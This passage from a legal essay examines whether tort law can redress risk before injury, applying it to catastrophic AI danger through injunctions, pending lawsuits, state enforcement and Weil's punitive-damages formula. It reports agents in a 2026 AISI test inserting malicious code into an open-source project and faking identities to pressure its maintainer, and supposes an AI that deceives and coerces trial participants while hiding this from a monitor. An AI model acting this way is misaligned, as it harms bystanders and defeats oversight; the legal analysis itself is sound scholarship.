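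Once the danger has passed, the only remedies left are monetary. The proposal would reserve punitive damages for outrageous conduct, such as recklessness, and treats surrender of profits as most appropriate when the defendant knowingly skipped a precaution to save money. Sugar (2016), in *Resolving Dilemmas in Canadian Class Actions by Reconsidering Private Law Principles*, also defended surrender of profits in negligence. Sugar saw no principled reason to let a person recover the profits from a violation of her property rights but not from a violation of her personal rights. Four years later, the Supreme Court of Canada rejected the idea in *Babstock*, the case about video lottery machines.

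Adar and Perry are most cautious about risk-based damages. Without an injury to measure, a court would have to estimate how likely the illness was and how bad it would have been. They also think such damages would mainly serve to deter negligence, and the ordinary threat of liability may already deter it enough.

The proposal would change little for the people Fortune endangered. His glance was careless but not outrageous, he gained almost nothing from it, and token damages would not be worth suing for.

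### Injunctions against injuries that have not happened

Courts can already forbid some threatened wrongs before they happen by granting a quia timet ("because he fears") injunction. According to Capper's *“Newcomer” Injunctions* (2025), English courts now prefer the term "precautionary" injunction.

A claimant does not have to prove a fixed probability of harm. In *Hooper v Rogers*, an English case from 1974, the Court of Appeal held that the required likelihood of injury "is not an absolute standard" and that the aim is justice between the parties. Cooley's *High Court Endorses Seven Principles for Securing Precautionary Injunctions* reports that some later judgments require a "strong probability" of a tort and others a "sufficiently real and imminent risk" of one. Under a two-stage test summarized in Landmark Chambers' *procedural aspects*, courts also consider whether the harm would be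 grave and irreparable. Capper explains that "imminent" means only that the claim is not premature, but adds that a court acting too early might stifle innovation.

Judges also consider what the order would cost. In *Redland Bricks v Morris*, which van Boom describes, a company's digging had caused part of a neighbour's land to slip, and more was likely to slip. The court refused to order the company to prevent this, because the work would have cost £35,000 and the further damage would have been at most £1,600.

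These injunctions are poorly suited to negligence because negligence is not a tort until someone suffers harm. A worker seeking an injunction must therefore show that she will probably be injured, and most careless conduct is unlikely to injure any particular person. The employer who won't install the ventilation system is plainly negligent, but each of his workers has a 99% chance of staying well.

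van Boom considers two similar cases, an employee with a 1% chance of serious illness from a noxious substance and schoolchildren with a 1% chance of inhaling a fatal asbestos fibre. He suggests that English, French and German courts would all step in, but he isn't sure of it. French courts have acted against some dangers of this kind. One ordered a golf club to rebuild a fairway, a bunker and a hole because stray balls endangered the neighbours, though it relied on rules about what neighbours must put up with.

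Van Boom thinks that tort law becomes a tax on dangerous conduct if courts would make an employer pay for an illness but would not stop him from risking it. He tells the story of Lucius Veratius, a rich Roman who enjoyed hitting strangers in the street. A slave followed him with a purse and paid each victim the legal penalty of 25 coins. Most people will agree that the law should have stopped Lucius and not just made him pay. But Ronen Avraham, who reviewed *Negligence Without Harm* for Jotwell in November 2022, pointed out that scholars who judge tort law by its efficiency accept treating liability for carelessness as a price. Lucius is also an easier case than the employer, since he was certain to hurt someone if nobody stopped him.

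Under the proposal, exposing the workers to the dust would itself be the tort. They could ask the court to stop a wrong already in progress, as a landowner can with a continuing trespass. They would have to show that the danger was unreasonable, but not that they would probably fall ill. If the workshop were still under construction and the danger had not begun, they would still need a quia timet injunction, but they would only have to show that the employer was likely to endanger them unreasonably.

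Adar and Perry say there are no negligence cases in which courts have granted these injunctions. There is at least one, the Australian case *Plaintiff S99* (2016). In *Sharma v Minister for the Environment*, Bromberg (2021) explained that the immigration minister in *Plaintiff S99* had already breached a duty of care and that the claimant urgently needed the order.

In *Sharma*, eight Australian children asked for an injunction to stop the environment minister from approving a coal mine extension. Burning the extra coal would release about 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, and the children feared injury from heatwaves, bushfires and other effects of climate change, mostly towards the end of the century. Bromberg held that the minister, in making her decision, owed them a duty to take reasonable care to avoid causing them personal injury. He treated a careless approval as a possible breach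 of duty decades before most of the injuries would occur, which is close to how Adar and Perry think of negligence.

He still refused the injunction. The children had not shown that approving the mine would necessarily be careless, since the minister might be able to attach conditions that made it reasonable. They also had not shown that she would probably breach her duty now that she knew about it. The harm was not imminent, and they might be able to return to court once she had decided. He said a lower threshold might be appropriate if claimants would otherwise lose their rights permanently.

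The ruling carries little authority, because an appeal court unanimously reversed the finding of a duty in March 2022, as *Is Climate Change Justiciable?* (Bush, 2022) reports. But it shows that claimants could still fail even if they did not have to prove a probable injury. When the danger lies in a decision that someone has yet to make, claimants must also persuade a judge that the person will make it carelessly.

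### Freedom, caution and the number of claims

Goldberg and Zipursky argued in *Unrealized Torts* that the harm requirement gives people a "buffer zone for free action", and that life without it might feel intolerable. Adar and Perry reply that the standard of care already balances one person's freedom against another's safety. They see no reason to protect a driver's freedom to take more risk than the standard allows.

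This is a good reply for people endangered by real carelessness, but it does not fully answer the worry. Careful people can be sued too, and even good drivers often make mistakes. A driver might reasonably accept a duty to watch the road and still not want every passer-by to be able to sue him for glancing away. The worry is much weaker when the defendant is an employer who has known about a danger for months.

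Another objection is that liability for both risks and injuries would make people too cautious. In the workshop, the employer's expected liability for injuries is $4,000 per worker. If he also had to pay $4,000 for the risk, his expected total would be $8,000, or $7,960 if a court deducted the earlier payment from the damages of anyone who fell ill.

Adar and Perry answer that a person can avoid all liability by taking reasonable care. The ventilation system costs $600 per worker, so the employer should install it whether he would otherwise owe $4,000 or $8,000. He gains nothing by doing more than reasonable care requires.

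This assumes that courts can recognize reasonable care. Suppose a precaution costs $150 and would prevent an expected loss of $100, so a reasonable person would skip it. If courts mistakenly call skipping it negligent but award only $100, people will still skip it. If people would have to pay $200, they will waste $150 on the precaution to avoid liability. Adar and Perry admit that such mistakes could make people too cautious, but think nobody knows how common they would be.

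The proposal would reduce the problem by relying on injunctions, which cost the defendant only the price of the precaution. If the court has judged the risk correctly, that price is lower than the expected harm. But a mistaken injunction would force the defendant to buy the $150 precaution directly, and courts are more likely to make mistakes before an accident has shown what the danger was.

Adar and Perry also suggest that each person should be able to sue only once, either for the risk or for the injury. This prevents double payment but could be very hard on claimants. A worker who accepted $4,000 for the risk and later developed the $400,000 illness would get nothing more, and Avraham notes in Jotwell that claimants may regret their choice. Adar and Perry concede that the rule might seem harsh. It would be harsher if it also applied to injunctions, because a worker who got the dust removed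 too late to prevent her illness would lose her claim for it. Limiting the rule to people who have already received money for the risk would avoid this. It would be fairer still to let those people sue for the injury and deduct the earlier payment from their damages.

Avraham also asks when the time limit for suing should start to run, a question as awkward for this proposal as for the view that risk is a harm. Adar and Perry suggest that courts could suspend the time limit until the harm appears.

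The most familiar objection is that courts would face too many claims. If a danger injures one person in a hundred, there are a hundred possible claimants for every one the law now recognizes. Adar and Perry expect few of them to sue. Pedestrians rarely find out that a passing driver was careless, patients seldom know that a doctor skipped a step, and people who do find out usually don't think it worth going to court when they weren't injured. This is probably right, but it means the proposal is workable partly because most of the people it is meant to protect would not sue.

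They accept that this answer does not cover mass exposure, where thousands of people may learn of the same danger from the news. In such cases, courts could combine the claims, demand stronger evidence from anyone seeking damages, or award everyone the same token sum. Courts could also refuse individual payments and allow only an injunction or a single award of punitive damages. A modest award to one claimant might be enough to make the defendant change his behavior, and would leave more money for people who later fall ill.

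These limits make the proposal practical but less fair. If the employer wronged all fifty workers, it is hard to justify giving one a punitive award and the others nothing. Adar and Perry acknowledge that they have no method for settling conflicts between fairness and the limits of the courts' resources. An injunction largely avoids this conflict, since a worker who gets the ventilation system installed also protects the other forty-nine.

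## Whether people endangered by AI development can seek redress before a catastrophe

A person who got a court to stop a company from carelessly building a dangerous AI model might protect everyone in the world, just as a worker who gets a ventilation system installed protects everyone else in the workshop. But she would be asking the court to act before anyone had died, so she would face the same harm requirement as the people in Fortune's street.

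Making people wait until they are injured to sue works badly for AI, even if the disaster falls far short of human extinction, because the company responsible may be unable to pay for the harm. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* that Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading. If a court valued each life at $10 million, a company worth that much could pay for about 175,000 deaths, and only if its shares held their price after it had caused them.

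Insurance might not compensate the victims of a catastrophe. Anthropic told investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which opened a lawsuit against the leading AI developers. A larger disaster might leave no working courts, and the largest would leave no survivors to bring a claim.

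### A hypothetical developer

In a hypothetical case, a developer trains an AI model but skips $200 million of safety tests that any reasonable developer would have run and that would have revealed a serious danger in time to remove it. On the available evidence, there is now a 0.1% chance that the model will kill all eight billion people alive. Ruth, a bus driver in Ohio who has never used the developer's products, finds out and sues before anyone is injured.

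Under McCarthy's direct payment rule, the developer would owe each person the value of a life multiplied by the chance of losing it:

- 0.1% × $10 million = $10,000 for each person
- $10,000 × 8 billion people = $80 trillion in all

That sum is more than half of what the world produces in a year, and about 46 times Anthropic's value when it went public. A developer worth $1.75 trillion could give each person about $219 if it handed over everything it had. It could pay everyone in full only if the risk were below about one in 46,000.

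Under the natural lottery rule, the developer would pay nothing today. Its promise to pay later could not compensate Ruth for the danger, because after a catastrophe the company would be bankrupt and the people it owed would be dead. The rule would also give the developer no extra reason to be careful.

An injunction would cost far less than damages. An order to run the missing tests would cost $200 million regardless of the size of the risk, or 2.5 cents for each person it protected.

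### What each theory would give Ruth

| Theory | What Ruth could get today | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Coleman's annulment thesis | Nothing, though the developer might owe a common fund the $200 million it saved | She has no loss to cancel |
| Coleman's mixed conception | Nothing | She has no wrongful loss to repair |
| Weinrib's correlativity | No damages, but perhaps an injunction | Nobody has injured her, but courts may prevent a wrong |
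| Ripstein's right to one's means | No damages, but perhaps an injunction | She can still use her body and property as she likes, but the model threatens both |
| Stephen Perry's outcome responsibility | No damages | Risk is not a harm, and there is no bad outcome yet |
| Goldberg and Zipursky's civil recourse | No damages, but perhaps an order to reduce the danger | The tort is incomplete, but people may have to aid those they endanger |
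| Risk as a harm (Finkelstein, Oberdiek) | Damages | The danger itself makes her worse off |
| Ramakrishnan's duties and rights | No compensation, but perhaps an apology or another remedy | The developer broke a duty of care but has not injured her |
| McCarthy's right against risk | $10,000 | A guarantee to pay later would be worthless |
| Adar and Perry's proposal | An injunction, and perhaps nominal or punitive damages | Carelessly endangering her is already a tort |

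Coleman's theory offers the least help. Ruth has no loss to repair before the catastrophe, and she is dead afterwards, so the developer's duty to repair never arises in time to benefit her.

Weinrib's and Ripstein's theories offer her more support, because an order to run the tests would protect rights to her body and property that both think she already has. Neither theory determines how likely an injury must be before a court intervenes. English judges have sometimes required a "strong probability" before granting a quia timet injunction. A 0.1% risk falls far short of that threshold, which comes from case law rather than from correlativity.

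Ruth could not argue, as the lodger who stayed indoors because of the rifle range could, that the danger has restricted her freedom. She has nowhere safer to go, so she has no reason to change her plans and keeps driving her bus. If her complaint were measured by lost freedom, a danger that nobody could escape would count for less than one that people could avoid by staying at home, which is hard to accept.

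Goldberg and Zipursky's duty to aid people one has endangered fits Ruth's case better. That duty might require an employer to pay for scans, and it might require the developer to run the tests, disconnect the model from the internet or delete it. A court could order any of these steps without deciding that the developer had already wronged her. The practical reasons for keeping Fortune out of court are also weak here, because the danger is ongoing and the developer knows about it.

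McCarthy allows people to infringe a right when doing so does enough good, so the developer might argue that its model will cure diseases. A 0.1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths. If only expected deaths matter, a model certain to save nine million lives would justify that risk. Many people will reject this calculation because it treats extinction as just a large number of deaths. But even someone who accepts it can object that the developer could have spent $200 million on tests and had the same benefits without the danger.

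On Finkelstein's account, Ruth gets damages only if the danger is objective. An observer who knew every detail of the model and its surroundings might know that it would never kill anyone, in which case Ruth was never in danger in Finkelstein's sense. Placani's idea of an insult to dignity may apply more easily to the developer than to Fortune, at least if the developer knew the odds and went ahead, although neither was aiming at anyone.

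### A danger that everyone shares

The developer's lawyers could argue that a danger to the whole world is a public matter and wrongs nobody in particular. The law of public nuisance, which covers interference with the health, safety or comfort of a whole community, supports them. Under California's Civil Code, a private person can sue over a public nuisance only if it is "specially injurious" to that person, and Ruth is in the same danger as everybody else.

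But sharing a complaint with others doesn't weaken it. Someone who poisons a reservoir wrongs each person who drinks from it. The special injury rule makes more sense as a way to spare defendants thousands of lawsuits about the same thing. Because the rule is about who should bring the case, it doesn't show that a shared danger wrongs no one.

Ruth's own risk is also substantial. About 40,000 Americans die on the roads each year, or roughly one in 8,500. The developer has exposed Ruth to more than eight times that risk, and her risk would be the same if she were the only person in danger.

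Weinrib's argument that a risk does not single out a victim is unusually weak in this case. When Fortune looked away, nobody could say which pedestrian he would hit, if any. An extinction would kill everyone, so we already know that Ruth would be one of the victims, without waiting for the injury to identify her. Weinrib could then reply only that her rights are still intact.

Courts will nevertheless find it easier to help a person who is threatened individually. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a suit by a claimant identified only as Doe, who alleges that the chatbot worsened a stalker's delusions and helped him plan violence. The man is due to be released from custody, and Doe wants an injunction before he can use ChatGPT again. The complaint identifies one dangerous user, who has already faced criminal charges.

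*Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, published in Scientific American, describes a federal suit to keep OpenAI's products out of Hawaii until the company could show that it had adequate safety measures. The plaintiff relied partly on warnings that AI could threaten human existence. The Supreme Court said in *TransUnion* that a claimant seeking an injunction in federal court must show a sufficiently imminent and substantial risk of harm, which is much harder to do for a general danger than for a particular stalker.

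### How certain the risk must be

Courts can estimate the danger from asbestos because many people have breathed it and doctors have counted how many fell ill. No such count exists for AI extinction, so any figure for Ruth's risk would have to come from experiments and expert judgment, which would make it an epistemic risk. That would not defeat her claim, because courts already judge carelessness by the evidence the defendant had, but it makes damages nearly impossible to calculate. If the risk were 0.001% instead of 0.1%, the direct payment would fall to $100 each, or $800 billion in all, which a company worth $1.75 trillion could conceivably pay. If it were 1%, the total would be $800 trillion.

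Ruth could quote the industry's leaders. Irreplaceable Education Fund's complaint cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. A company can't easily dismiss its own chief executive as an alarmist. But Amodei was talking about AI in general, and his estimate could include outcomes in which some people survive.

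Ruth also has to prove how much danger this developer added. Suppose all developers together create a 1% chance of extinction, and rivals would soon build something almost as dangerous if this one stopped. Stopping this developer might reduce the total only to 0.99%. The risk it added to her would then be valued at $1,000, not $10,000.

One judge has restricted expert testimony about extinction from AI. Before the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the company tried to exclude testimony by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about advanced AI. The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a doomer in court* reports that OpenAI called Russell's views "speculative" and "alarmist", although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed a 2023 statement with Russell about the risk of extinction. At the trial, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI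 Extinction Scenarios*, Judge Gonzalez Rogers sided with the defence and limited an expert to "the risks I’ve found credible". Musk's lawsuit did not seek protection from extinction, so the ruling does not settle whether such a risk could support an injunction.

A court needs a less exact estimate of risk to grant an injunction than to award damages. With eight billion lives at stake, a developer would have to spend $200 million on tests under Learned Hand's formula even if the tests removed a risk of only one in 400 million, so the court wouldn't need to know whether the risk was 0.1% or 0.001%.

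However, this makes the argument too easy, because almost anyone could allege a one-in-400-million chance that a new technology will kill everybody, and no developer could prove otherwise. Before multiplying that chance by the harm, a court would need evidence of a specific way the danger could arise and a specific precaution the developer neglected. Ruth has evidence of both in the hypothetical, because the missing tests would have found the problem.

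A claimant might also cite Justice Bromberg's suggestion in *Sharma* that a court could accept a lower probability of harm if claimants would otherwise lose their rights permanently, as they would if humanity went extinct. However, his finding of a duty of care was overturned on appeal.

### A test that endangered strangers

Smaller incidents can give courts firmer evidence than opinion. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute gave the agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters. Its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and discovered that agents had acted against real people and organizations without permission. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports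 that agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting it.

In October, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, which examines why Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had attacked the project. The institute classed the attack as a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on.

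Users of the software who came to no harm were in much the same position as Fortune's pedestrians. The malicious code might have reached them, and most presumably never knew. They could not sue in negligence without damage, even if they could show that somebody was careless. The maintainer has a more personal grievance, because the agents chose the maintainer's project and lied to the maintainer directly. But a claim for deceit would also require a loss from relying on the lies.

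Adar and Perry's proposal would remove this obstacle, but a claimant would still have to show carelessness and choose a defendant. AISI set up the test and disabled some of the safeguards, while Anthropic built the model. A court awarding nominal damages might at least establish which of them should have prevented the attack. If similar tests were continuing, an order to isolate them from the internet would be more useful.

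The incident also weakens the objection that near misses leave no evidence. AISI could examine what its agents had done, whereas nobody recorded how long Fortune looked at the shoe sale. Anyone who now runs a similar test without isolating it will struggle to argue that such an attack was unforeseeable. The evidence is much less useful to Ruth, because a court can infer little from an attack on one software project about the chance that a model will kill everyone.

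### The suits to stop AI development

On November 12, 2026, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in a California state court. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the four nonprofits want an injunction that bars each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best it had when the suit was filed. They also want the court to stop the companies from letting AI systems run research on more capable successors.

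The nonprofits are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law rather than in negligence. That law allows private claimants to seek injunctions against unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the practices they consider unlawful, which include deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks or can escape their developers' control. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits also call these practices a public nuisance and point to future harm as well as past incidents. No court had ruled on the claims by mid-November.

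Even under this law, a private claimant must have lost money or property because of the practice she complains of. According to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threats from AI. This may be enough, because in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) the California Supreme Court let an organization sue after its staff had spent time responding to an insurer's policy.

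A claim about the possible end of humanity may therefore depend on whether four organizations can account for their staff's time. Ruth could not bring the claim because she has spent nothing. As in the medical monitoring cases, claimants can get into court because of their expenses rather than the danger, although here they are asking for much more than those expenses.

By contrast, people who want AI sooner may have an ordinary financial complaint. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes an antitrust suit alleging that the four companies coordinated a slowdown, which may have harmed paying subscribers. Unlike people whom the same product might kill, subscribers who get a worse product for their money can point to a loss today.

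### Public enforcement

State officials can avoid most of these difficulties because they sue on behalf of the public and need no injury of their own. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, mainly over the safety of children who use ChatGPT. In September it asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the motion cites several incidents in which OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems. Claims Journal reports that the motion was still pending in November, and that OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards.

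Eight more states sued OpenAI in October. Like Florida, they mostly allege harm that has already happened. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they accuse the company of endangering children and misleading consumers, but some also want to restrict self-improving models unless the developer can show that the models are aligned with human values.

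Legislatures have also favored enforcement by officials over private lawsuits. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* explains that each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million, but only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that whistleblowers can sue over retaliation. An engineer fired for reporting that Ruth was in danger would have a claim under the Act, but Ruth would not. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also leaves enforcement to the attorney general.

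The European Union has a broader law that individuals can use, but it requires damage. Its product liability directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software, including AI, as a product. A person can recover without proving fault if a defective product causes death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property or the loss of personal data files. The directive doesn't cover exposure to risk alone, so it would not help Ruth unless the danger had made her ill.

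Public enforcement avoids the harm requirement more completely than any tort theory does. If a developer files a false safety report, a regulator can act without identifying a victim or putting a dollar value on the danger. Reports can also reach officials quickly. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* states that developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

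But the maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million, which is to a company worth $1.75 trillion roughly what 57 cents is to a millionaire. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, amendments cut the maximum from $10 million. They also narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm, so a law meant to prevent catastrophes partly restores the harm requirement. And a developer can publish an honest plan, follow it and still build something very dangerous.

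Officials may also decline to act. The Trump administration has so far avoided large-scale regulation of AI because it fears falling behind China, according to Claims Journal. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord that calls for companies to commission outside safety checks, but EconoTimes reports that the accord contains no sanctions. A right to seek an injunction would be most valuable to endangered people when officials decline to act.

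If everyone had such a right, any one of eight billion people might persuade a judge to halt a technology that many others want. Patients who might benefit from AI research would not be represented in court, and developers in other countries could carry on. These are good reasons for a court to hesitate before granting the nonprofits' request to halt a whole industry. They are much weaker against the order Ruth wants, because it would only make one developer run tests that it should have run anyway.

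## Charging developers for catastrophic risk when a smaller harm occurs

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has proposed a way to charge developers for the risk of a catastrophe without letting everyone at risk sue. Ruth would still have no claim until an AI system injured her. But if a system injured someone in a way that suggested it could easily have caused a catastrophe, the victim could recover compensation for the injury and punitive damages for the risk of the catastrophe.

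In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) calls a risk uninsurable if the harm would be so large that nobody could enforce an award of compensation. Since a developer will never pay for such a harm after it happens, Weil would make it pay for the risk after a warning incident, meaning a smaller harm with similar causes. Weil describes this as pulling liability forward. A revised version of the paper, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, is due to appear in the *Oregon Law Review* in 2027.

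### The clinical trial

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces some of them, and hides this from the staff and from another AI system monitoring it. The drug makes 100 participants ill, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. A jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe that would cause $1 trillion of damage on average. The expected damage is $2 billion, so each of the 100 participants receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

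The general formula appears in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| S | Punitive damages for one plaintiff | $20 million |
| N | Expected uninsurable harm from the developer's conduct | $2 billion |
| CP | Compensation for this plaintiff's injury | $100,000 |
| CT | Total expected harm of the kind a developer can pay for | $10 million |
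| EP | How far precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also reduce the uninsurable risk | Same for everyone |
| EA | The average of EP over all the injuries | Same as EP |

Weil measures EP as an elasticity. If precautions that halve a plaintiff's expected injury also halve the uninsurable risk, the elasticity is 1. If they cut the uninsurable risk by only 10%, it is 0.2.

Suppose the system deceived fifty of the participants and gave the other fifty the wrong dose because of an ordinary software bug. Preventing the deception might require a better-behaved system and so have an elasticity of 1, while fixing the bug has an elasticity of 0.2. The average is 0.6, so each deceived participant gets about $33 million and each of the others about $7 million. The developer still pays $2 billion in total, but it has more to gain from preventing deception than from fixing the bug.

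The weighting affects how the damages are divided among the plaintiffs but doesn't reduce the total. If the bug had injured its fifty victims and the system had deceived nobody, the victims' elasticity would equal the average. They would then share the whole $2 billion, even though their injuries are little evidence of catastrophic risk. In his replies to comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil says that punitive damages should be available only to the extent that the same precautions would reduce both the smaller harm and the catastrophic one. The formula has no cut-off to enforce this limit, so a court would need to add one.

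The jury would have to estimate N as a reasonable developer would have when deploying the system. Weil suggests that experts could test whether the system was capable of causing various disasters and how likely it was to do so if it could. The experts could use the incident to decide which disasters to examine, but not to raise their estimates, because the developer didn't know about it in advance. Jurors may find this hard, since they will hear only about systems that have already failed. Weil replies that regulators must also estimate the danger, and must do so before anything has gone wrong.

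Taken literally, existing law would also set the damages that Weil wants to charge in advance at zero for a quick and painless extinction. He explained in the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk* (2024) that almost no American state allows recovery for the value of a dead person's life to that person. Relatives can recover for what they lost, but such an extinction would leave no relatives. Weil doubts that courts would apply the law so literally, but he would change the statutes.

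### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

In a February 2026 talk, Weil proposed combining punitive damages with strict liability and compulsory insurance (summarized in Berkman Klein Center, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, 2026).

To sue in negligence, the participants would have to identify something a reasonable developer would have done differently. Weil thinks they often couldn't, because nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe. Courts also rarely ask whether a defendant should have engaged in an activity at all. They would consider whether a driver was texting, for example, but seldom whether his trip was worth the danger to pedestrians. Weil would therefore apply strict liability to training and deploying some AI systems, which he regards as abnormally dangerous activities, like blasting or keeping a tiger.

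He has also worked on narrower bills in Rhode Island and New York, which The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms* describes. These bills would make a developer strictly liable if its model did something that would be a tort if a human did it, as long as neither the user nor any intermediary intended or could have anticipated it.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan thinks Weil underestimates negligence. Courts can find that a company should not have sold a drug at all, and Lord Reid, a judge in the House of Lords, wrote in a 1951 case that people should not play cricket on a ground if they can't do so without substantial risk. A developer that defended itself by saying it had no way to control its model would probably invite punitive damages under present law.

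Ramakrishnan adds that strict liability can fail when the harm is very large. Suppose a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% chance of $1 trillion in damage. The other is more profitable but carries a 1% chance of $5 trillion in damage. Under strict liability, the developer loses everything in either disaster, so it has no reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer took reasonable care.

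This is a good objection to strict liability alone, but Weil's punitive damages partly answer it. The expected uninsurable harm is $10 billion for the safer release and $50 billion for the more dangerous one, so a warning incident would cost the developer $40 billion more if it had chosen the latter. This answer depends on the developer expecting such an incident.

Compulsory insurance is meant for developers who underestimate the danger. The required cover would grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, and a developer could not deploy the model unless it found an insurer willing to sell it an affordable policy or raised enough money to insure itself. The size of the policies available would also help determine which harms count as uninsurable. Weil said in the AXRP interview that policies were usually limited to about $10 billion, although his paper assumed a limit of $1 trillion.

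Insurers have since become more reluctant to cover AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Some states, including California and New York, also bar insurers from covering punitive damages. Unless legislatures changed that rule, insurers there would have no reason to include the charge for uninsurable risk in their premiums.

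### Paying one person for danger to others

Cardozo would not let Palsgraf rely on a wrong to somebody else. The trial participants have injuries of their own, which entitle them to $100,000 each, but almost all of the $20 million is for danger to other people. If the $1 trillion of damage had been spread evenly across 340 million Americans, each participant would have lost about $3,000, and a 0.2% chance of that loss is worth about $6. Even if the catastrophe were certain to kill a participant, a 0.2% chance of losing a life valued at $10 million is worth $20,000.

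Weinrib would object that the reason for the award does not connect the plaintiff to the developer. The money goes to the injured person, and only after an injury, but the amount depends on the danger to everyone. Another developer that deployed an identical system would pay nothing if the system happened to injure nobody.

The usual defence of unequal liability does not work here either. Fate could not complain about owing more than Fortune, because his debt matched what Hurt had lost. The developer owes $2 billion after causing $10 million of harm, so the loss does not explain how much more it owes than its luckier competitor.

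Weil answers that punitive damages exist mainly to deter, and that compensation is a welcome by-product. On this view, the aim is for developers to expect to pay for the risks they take, and who receives the money matters little. The policy is coherent, but it gives up the idea that the developer owes the award to the plaintiff for what it did to her. Under strict liability, the developer might not even have been careless towards her.

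A civil recourse theorist could say that the danger to everyone makes the wrong to each participant worse, at least if the developer knew about it. A person has more reason to resent a company that injured her while knowingly risking everyone's lives than one that made an ordinary mistake. This might justify a larger award, but not one calculated by adding up the risk to 340 million other people.

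Weil also proposes paying part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund. Indiana, for example, already sends three-quarters of punitive awards to a fund for victims of violent crime. If the participants kept 1% of the $2 billion, each would still receive $200,000, which is probably enough to make suing worthwhile. The rest could pay for research that made everyone safer.

This is the best reply to Cardozo's principle, because nobody would collect much for danger to others. It also suits McCarthy's theory better than paying the plaintiffs does. If everyone has a right against risk, the $2 billion belongs to everyone the developer endangered, and sending each of them $6 would be wasteful. But the plaintiff would then be collecting a public charge for a commission. The case for leaving this to her is practical, since she has a reason to sue when officials do not, and her lawsuit may uncover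 evidence that they lack.

### Constitutional limits

Current law usually allows punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. A state legislature could remove that requirement, but not the limits that the U.S. Supreme Court has derived from the Constitution's guarantee of due process.

In *BMW of North America v. Gore* (1996), the carmaker had repainted a damaged car and sold it as new. An Alabama jury awarded the buyer $4,000 in compensation and $4 million in punitive damages, and the state's highest court cut the punitive award to $2 million. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this was still grossly excessive. It told courts to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compared with the harm or potential harm to the plaintiff, and what penalties the law set for similar conduct.

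In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), an insurer had refused to settle claims against a customer, exposing him to a judgment far above his policy limit. The Court rejected punitive damages of $145 million on top of $1 million in compensation. It said that few punitive awards would be constitutional if their ratio to compensation exceeded single digits, although a higher ratio might be acceptable where especially bad conduct had caused little economic loss.

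Weil's award is 200 times the compensation. If it were nine times the compensation, each participant would receive $900,000 and the developer would pay $90 million, less than 5% of the expected uninsurable harm.

The reference to potential harm seems to help Weil. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Court had upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 in compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim much more. The lead opinion repeated a West Virginia court's example of a man who fires wildly into a crowd and breaks only a $10 pair of glasses. A jury could reasonably make him pay thousands of dollars. Weil says there is no precedent for basing punitive damages on unrealized risks. That is true of his formula, but it understates courts' willingness to consider potential harm.

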